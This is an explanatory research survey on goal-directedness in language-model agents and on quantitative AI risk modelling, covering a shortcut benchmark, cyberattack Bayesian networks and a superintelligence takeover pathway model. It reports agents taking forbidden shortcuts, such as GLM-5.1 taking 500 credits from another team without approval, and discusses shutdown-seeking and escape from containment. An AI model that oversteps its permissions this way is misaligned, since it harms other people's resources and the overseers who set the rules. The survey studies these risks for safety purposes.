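Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, avoid the search for a hidden goal by giving the model one and measuring how fully it uses its abilities to achieve it:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

*R* is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R_c is the result the model could achieve by fully using its abilities. A weak model can therefore score 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has.

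In one task, the model builds the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but every measurement is noisy. The researchers estimate R_c by separately testing how accurately the model measures a single block, then simulating the towers it would build with errors of that size. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model's measuring ability would allow 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16 cm. Its score is then 0.5. Other tasks require the model to plan two towers of nearly equal height, or to build them while the software randomly changes some of its actions and inserts irrelevant text.

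In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most were not fully goal-directed, even though no task used more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only one part of a larger task. Motivational prompts helped only somewhat. The study left out models trained to reason at length because those models often invented the environment's replies. Its results therefore may not hold for later agents.

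A model can also pursue something that doesn't help with its task. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, navigate grids written as text. When a locked door blocked the path, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs. Of its suboptimal moves, 75% went towards the key.

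In a diagram of the task without the door, no path runs from the key to the utility node, so there is no instrumental control incentive on having the key. The incentive tests correctly rule out a reason to fetch the key, but the agent can still fetch it, plausibly because the model has learned to associate keys with progress.

Arghal and colleagues conclude that researchers should examine a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. They recovered a rough map of the grid, and some of the moves the model was planning, from the activity inside GPT-OSS-20B. They also cite a 2025 proof by Bellot and colleagues that there are strict limits on inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour when the agent's model of the world differs from the world itself.

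### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve many different goals in an unchanging environment must also have learned a model of that environment.

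The 2025 theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and that the probabilities of moving between states stay the same over time. The agent must be able to see which state it is in and get from any state to any other. For each goal it is given with up to *n* steps, where *n* is more than 1, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

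Under these assumptions, the agent's choices are enough to work out the probability *P* that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if *P* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for an agent that can handle goals with 11 steps, and at most 0.07 for one that can handle 101.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent a choice between two mutually exclusive goals. For instance, the observer could ask the agent to try an action 100 times and succeed either at most 30 times or more than 30 times. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its choice gives information about the action's probability of success. Repeating the question with other thresholds narrows the estimate.

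An agent that pursues only the immediate results of its next action does not need such a model. Richens and colleagues show that it can be optimal even when nothing about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. Their theorem does not cover environments that the agent sees only in part, which include most of those where language-model agents work. It also does not show that an agent uses its model to plan.

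The assumption of competence at every goal is strict, but the method can work without it. In an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the researchers studied agents that failed completely at some goals and still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

These theorems give some support to the assumption that a capable agent can exploit the paths in its environment, but they do not identify its utility node. The 2025 theorem does not guarantee that the agent knows which way every arrow points. If two quantities change at the same moment, an agent can plan perfectly using their joint probabilities without knowing which one causes the other. An agent that must adapt to changes in the environment does need to know this, so an agent could be excellent at its usual tasks and still respond badly when someone intervenes on one of those quantities.

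### Whether goals depend on the observer

In August 2025, Rajcic and Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen argued in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a goal-directedness score describes how well a system fits the observer's model, not a property of the system itself.

They argue that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse running towards cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and all three hypotheses predict the same run. The observer chooses between these hypotheses when she chooses the variables.

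They also object that a causal influence diagram has only one agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, each has to predict what the other will do, and diagrams with several agents can become too large to solve. The objection is fair for language-model agents that work with people and with one another. But Koller and Milch's method can make some of these diagrams easier to solve by splitting a game into smaller ones and solving those in turn.

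They argue that looking inside the system does not solve the problem either, because different internal states can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about language models, since networks with very different weights can compute the same thing. Arghal and colleagues had more success using a model's activity during a task, although the map and plan they found there are not the same as a goal.

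The two sides partly agree. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges that its score depends heavily on the choice of variables, and recommends treating the score as the evidence those variables provide. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings.

An analyst can predict an agent's behaviour without settling whether it really has the goal she attributes to it, but she needs a utility function that still predicts well in new situations. A good fit in familiar situations does not guarantee this. When polarising posts become unpopular, a recommender that seemed to maximise polarisation may turn out to have been maximising clicks. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather watch agents act in realistic simulations than try to identify their goals.

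### Shortcuts in realistic tasks

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), a benchmark published in May 2026, does something similar. It tests whether agents break rules when doing so helps them finish a job. The benchmark concerns instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same things, such as resources and protection from shutdown, because these are useful for almost any goal.

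The benchmark has seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The agent can scale down services and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Each task has eight versions. The researchers ran ten models three times on every version, 1,680 runs in total, and software checked the final state of the files and services to see whether the agent had used the shortcut.

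The agents used it in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never used it. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73. The different versions of the tasks show what made shortcuts more common:

| Change | Compared with | Effect on the rate of shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Official route blocked | Baseline | +15.7 points |
| Shortcut permitted | Baseline | +6.2 points |
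| Rules made vague | Baseline | +4.8 points |
| Success described as critical | Baseline | No change |
| Permitted shortcut made useless | Shortcut permitted and useful | −7.6 points |

The last row is the closest to a direct test of a prediction from a graph. When the shortcut is useful, a diagram of the credits task contains this path:

Transfer → Team's credits → Task completed

Making the shortcut useless breaks the path and so removes the instrumental control incentive on the credits. As expected from the graph, the behaviour almost disappeared, although the agents were still allowed to take the shortcut.

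The graph is much less helpful for comparing the baseline with the blocked version. A transfer can complete the task in both, so both can have the same graph. But the agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 baseline runs and in 37 of 210 runs when the official route was blocked. The difference comes from the diagram's numerical values, since an agent in the baseline can complete the task without breaking any rules.

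If completing the task were the only utility node, every optimal policy would use the shortcut when nothing else worked. In the other 173 blocked runs, the agents did not use it. Some may have failed to find the shortcut, but others clearly decided against it. In matched runs of the credits task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

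An analyst could explain this restraint by adding a utility node for following the rules. She would then need to know how much weight each model gives to rules and to results, and those weights would have to differ between GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5. If she can find the weights only by observing what the models do, the diagram describes their behaviour but did not predict it.

The weights may not be stable either. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs. Three changes each reduced this to 4 of 18: reminding the agent to report obstacles instead of breaking the rules, spelling out the rule in the prompt, and giving the agent an official way to report that it was stuck.

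Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues used other models to review the records of all 86 cases. The review indicated that the agent had taken a shortcut to complete the task in 83 cases, and in 74 of those it had tried the official route first. This suggests that the agents were mostly trying to finish their assigned tasks, and the researchers found no sign of coherent planning against users. The tasks were short and had no real users or lasting consequences, so the rates may differ in actual use.

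### Incentives outside the agent's decision

Describing success as critical had no effect on the rate of shortcuts. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, November 2026), a paper on long-lived personal assistants, argues that an incentive matters only if it enters the agent's own decision problem, which may explain why this kind of wording can fail.

He shows formally that if two situations give an agent the same options and the same payoffs, its best action is the same in both. He calls this trivial but useful as a test. To affect the agent's best action, an incentive has to change what the agent can do, what it gains or what it believes. A budget that the agent cannot spend changes none of these. A prompt that promises a bonus can change only the agent's beliefs, and only if the agent takes the promise seriously.

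Su tested this with two language models on 60 tasks, in 240 runs. The success rate was 90% without incentives and 87% when the model was told that its bonus and continued employment depended on success, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sending the more valuable tasks to a stronger model with more time to think, and letting it retry failed tasks, raised the rate to 100%.

The experiment is too small to show that such promises have no effect, because the models nearly always succeeded on three of the four kinds of task. A more capable model with a second attempt would do better whatever it was pursuing, so the improvement from the stronger model is not evidence about incentives. Su's argument does not imply that prompts have no effect either. The reminder in the Gemini follow-up greatly reduced the number of shortcuts, although it changed no payoff.

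When reading incentives from a graph, it is easy to miss the distinction between training and deployment. A developer's reward is a utility node for the training process, which adjusts the model to earn more of it. Once training ends and the weights are fixed, the reward can affect the model's behaviour only through the policy it has learned. Predicting the deployed model's behaviour from the training reward therefore requires evidence that training produced a near-optimal policy, and that this policy still does what earned the reward in new situations. A user's request adds another objective, which the model may follow only in part.

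## Estimating the risks of AI with influence diagrams

Governments and AI developers face decisions such as whether to release a model or restrict access to it. Some analysts use influence diagrams to help with these decisions, much as SRI did for its clients. In these diagrams, the decision-maker is a person or an organisation, and the AI system is one of the things they are uncertain about.

### Building a risk model

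The analyst starts with a harmful outcome and works out which events could lead to it. She gives each event a node, draws the arrows between them and fills in the probabilities, using records where they exist and experts' judgements otherwise. She then adds the available decisions and their costs, finds the best policy, and varies each input to see which ones change the best policy.

In an invented example, criminals attack a company in two steps, first breaking into its network and then copying its data. A successful attack does damage of 100. The criminals have a capable AI model with probability 0.5. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 if they have one and 0.2 if they don't. The model's developer can restrict access at a cost of 14, which lowers the probability that the criminals have a capable model to 0.25.

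Engineers often analyse such problems with a fault tree. It starts from the outcome they want to avoid, called the top event, and branches down into the events that could cause it. An AND gate means that the event above it requires all the events below it, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), an American study of nuclear reactors in 1975 was the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.

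In a simple fault tree for the attack, an AND gate joins the two steps. Each step succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.25. But the steps aren't independent, because a capable model would help with both. The correct probability is 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34.

| | Attack succeeds, open access | Attack succeeds, restricted access | Expected damage avoided |
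|---|---|---|---|
| Steps treated as independent | 0.25 | 0.1225 | 12.75 |
| Shared cause included | 0.34 | 0.19 | 15 |

Restricting access costs 14, so the simple fault tree leads the developer to the wrong decision. The error grows with the number of steps. For ten such steps with open access, multiplying their probabilities gives about 0.1%, while the correct answer is about 5%.

An engineer can correct the tree by adding the shared cause as a separate event and repeating it wherever it has an effect, or by using a correction for common causes. In a Bayesian network or influence diagram, the shared cause is a single node with an arrow to each step.

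The developer's decision also depends on how much a capable model helps. If each step succeeded with probability 0.7 with such a model, instead of 0.8, restricting access would avoid damage of only 11.25, which is less than it costs. If each step succeeded with probability 0.1 without one, instead of 0.2, the best choice would stay the same. A study of what criminals can do with a capable model therefore has a higher value of information than a study of what they can do without one.

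### Pathways to a superintelligence catastrophe

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, combine a fault tree with parts of an influence diagram. They consider an AI that repeatedly improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people and powerful enough to take over the world. The top event is a global catastrophe, which requires six conditions:

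- it is possible for superintelligence to arise this way;
- people build an AI that can start the process;
- they fail to contain it;
- they fail to make its goals safe;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Further branches show how some of these conditions could come about. Five decision nodes represent possible interventions: boards to review risky research, support for safety research, enhancement of human abilities, restrictions built into an AI, and AIs that keep other AIs in check. Arrows run from each decision to events it might affect.

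Barrett and Baum took this structure from published work on superintelligence. They gave no probabilities, because estimating them rigorously would have required much more research. The model also has no utility node. It can help people see where an intervention might work, but they cannot use it to calculate which intervention is best.

Some of the logic is uncertain too. Barrett and Baum list four kinds of safety measure, including a catch-all, that designers could build in before the AI starts to improve itself. They do not know whether one kind would be enough or all four are necessary, so they label the gate "AND/OR?" and suggest giving each possibility a probability. This uncertainty could matter more than any of the missing numbers. If each measure had an independent 30% chance of failing, the designers' chance of failure would be less than 1% if one working measure were enough, and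 76% if they needed all four.

The six conditions also share a cause, the date when the AI is built. Barrett and Baum note that building it earlier could make its self-improvement slower and easier to contain, but would leave less time to make it safe. Someone who estimated the six probabilities separately and multiplied them would miss this connection. A network could include it as a node for the date, with arrows to both containment and goal safety.

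### A map of disagreements

Experts disagree about what such a model should contain. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt, building on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, to map their disagreements. The map begins with analogies and general beliefs about intelligence. It then covers ways of reaching high-level machine intelligence, how suddenly AI might improve, whether trained systems would develop objectives of their own, what safety research could change, and how people might lose control.

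The team based this structure on published work and discussions with experts, and built it in Analytica, a program for quantitative decision models. Users can enter their own probabilities, and the program estimates the probability of each outcome by random sampling. To demonstrate the model, the team used Joseph Carlsmith's argument, which estimates the probability of existential catastrophe from a series of other probabilities. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a later thesis, this argument served as the "inside view". The team used the model to weigh it against broader prior estimates.

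The team had planned to get probabilities from experts, but first had to check that the experts would be answering the same questions. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a post by the project, gives the example of "mesa-optimizers", trained systems that pursue objectives of their own. Researchers disagree about what the term means, so their estimates of how likely mesa-optimizers are to emerge may not be comparable. The team designed an exercise in which experts sort cards labeled with such terms into groups and explain their choices. When they wrote the post, they had tried it only among themselves.

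They considered long-range forecasts of AI extremely unreliable and planned to include this unreliability in the model as a factor that would lower confidence in all its results. They also thought the map might prove more valuable than any numbers.

The arrows in the map need not represent causes, but using the map to compare safety programmes would require causal arrows from each programme to the outcomes.

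### Estimating the damage from cyberattacks

The research organisation SaferAI has gone furthest in filling in the numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a general method, which Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model is a Bayesian network that estimates

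annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

An attack succeeds only if every step does, so

P(success) = Π P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B)

where sᵢ is success at step *i* and *B* is an AI model's score on a relevant benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. The benchmark scores have arrows to the steps and to the other factors, so a more capable AI can help with several parts of the attack at once.

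The researchers first estimated the damage without AI, using incident reports, other published data and experts' reviews. To test one reviewer, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three.

They then asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. A typical question was how likely a step was to succeed if the attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. The experts gave their best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. They discussed their answers as a group and then revised them. A full set required 50 such estimates from each expert, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's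 summary of the project, this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. They also had it make estimates for the ransomware scenario, to compare its answers with those of the human experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total damage than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

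The estimated damage was higher with the AI available in October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It was lower for espionage by the most capable states and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude's explanation was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that Claude often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those used for the baseline, which lowered the averages. At least part of the apparent fall in risk therefore came from how they obtained the numbers.

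The networks also show which steps limit attackers most. In the scenario with human estimates, attackers without AI had more trouble gaining extra privileges on a computer than moving between computers, but with the AI of late 2025, moving between computers was the harder step. A company deciding which defences to strengthen could use this result even if it did not trust the estimate of total damage.

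Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. Their models assume that defences stay the same, that each step either succeeds completely or fails, and that attackers can get around an AI's safeguards. They may also understate rare but enormous losses, and they do not cover entirely new kinds of attack.

They also contain no decision nodes, so a regulator would have to add her options and their costs. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), a report from the University of California, Berkeley, by Jackson and colleagues, proposes networks that come closer to this by including defences as nodes and estimating whether a risk has crossed a threshold that would trigger a response, such as pausing deployment.

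### Precise results from uncertain guesses

The main objection to all these models is that their estimates are no better than the expert guesses they are calculated from. Jackson and colleagues warn that extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy when data are scarce. Extra detail also adds correlations to estimate, since five inputs have 10 pairs that might be correlated and ten inputs have 45. Most current models assume that there are no correlations.

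Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe against past cases, as insurers can with models of flood risk, because no such catastrophe has happened and the purpose of the model is to help prevent one.

Defenders of the models reply that people have to make these decisions anyway, and that every choice implies some view of the probabilities. If an analyst writes down her assumptions, others can say which they reject. SaferAI points to the reactor study of 1975. The American nuclear regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979, but the study found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had focused on. The accident at Three Mile Island, also in 1979, began with faults of this kind. The precedent is encouraging, but engineers can test pumps and valves and count how often they fail, while a benchmark score is much less direct evidence of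 what a criminal will do with an AI model.

In a comment on SaferAI's summary, a reader, Fabien, argued that it would be more accurate to ask experts directly for the total damage. More attackers might appear if a type of attack became very profitable, and defenders might spend more if they lost too much money. An expert can account for these changes in an overall estimate, but the networks leave them out. He added that if experts agree on the individual steps but disagree on the total, they probably disagree with the model, and combining their answers hides this disagreement.

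Jakub Krys, a researcher at SaferAI, replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that, with a broad question, each expert may imagine a different scenario. He also cited older studies in which breaking a question down improved the estimates. But he agreed that combining the answers could undo the gain from asking narrow questions, and SaferAI had not compared the two methods. It hopes to use both, so that a gap between their overall estimates would reveal faults in the model. This would address Fabien's second point, since the experts would judge the model's structure as well as supply its numbers.

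Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions. Two models may give very different estimates of damage but the same answer about which intervention would help most, which may be all a decision-maker needs. Such agreement is reassuring only if the models do not share the same mistake. In the example of the two-step attack, every model that treated the steps as independent would lead to the wrong conclusion that the developer should leave access open.

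The models can also help people decide what evidence to collect. In the ransomware scenario, the estimated damage rose much more with scores on BountyBench, which uses real software vulnerabilities, than with scores on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The researchers think this is partly because the experts could learn more about actual attacks from BountyBench's realistic tasks. Evaluators could therefore learn more by building other realistic tests.

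For cyberattacks, real events can eventually correct the guesses. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, analysts will know something is wrong. Anthropic has classified the activities of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, using the same list of attack steps as SaferAI. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so it cannot show how common such attacks are, but it does show at which steps attackers use AI. Barrett and Baum's model cannot be corrected in a comparable way. Researchers can test some of its parts, such as whether a method of containment works on present systems, but they would have to rely on argument to judge whether the result would hold for a superintelligence.
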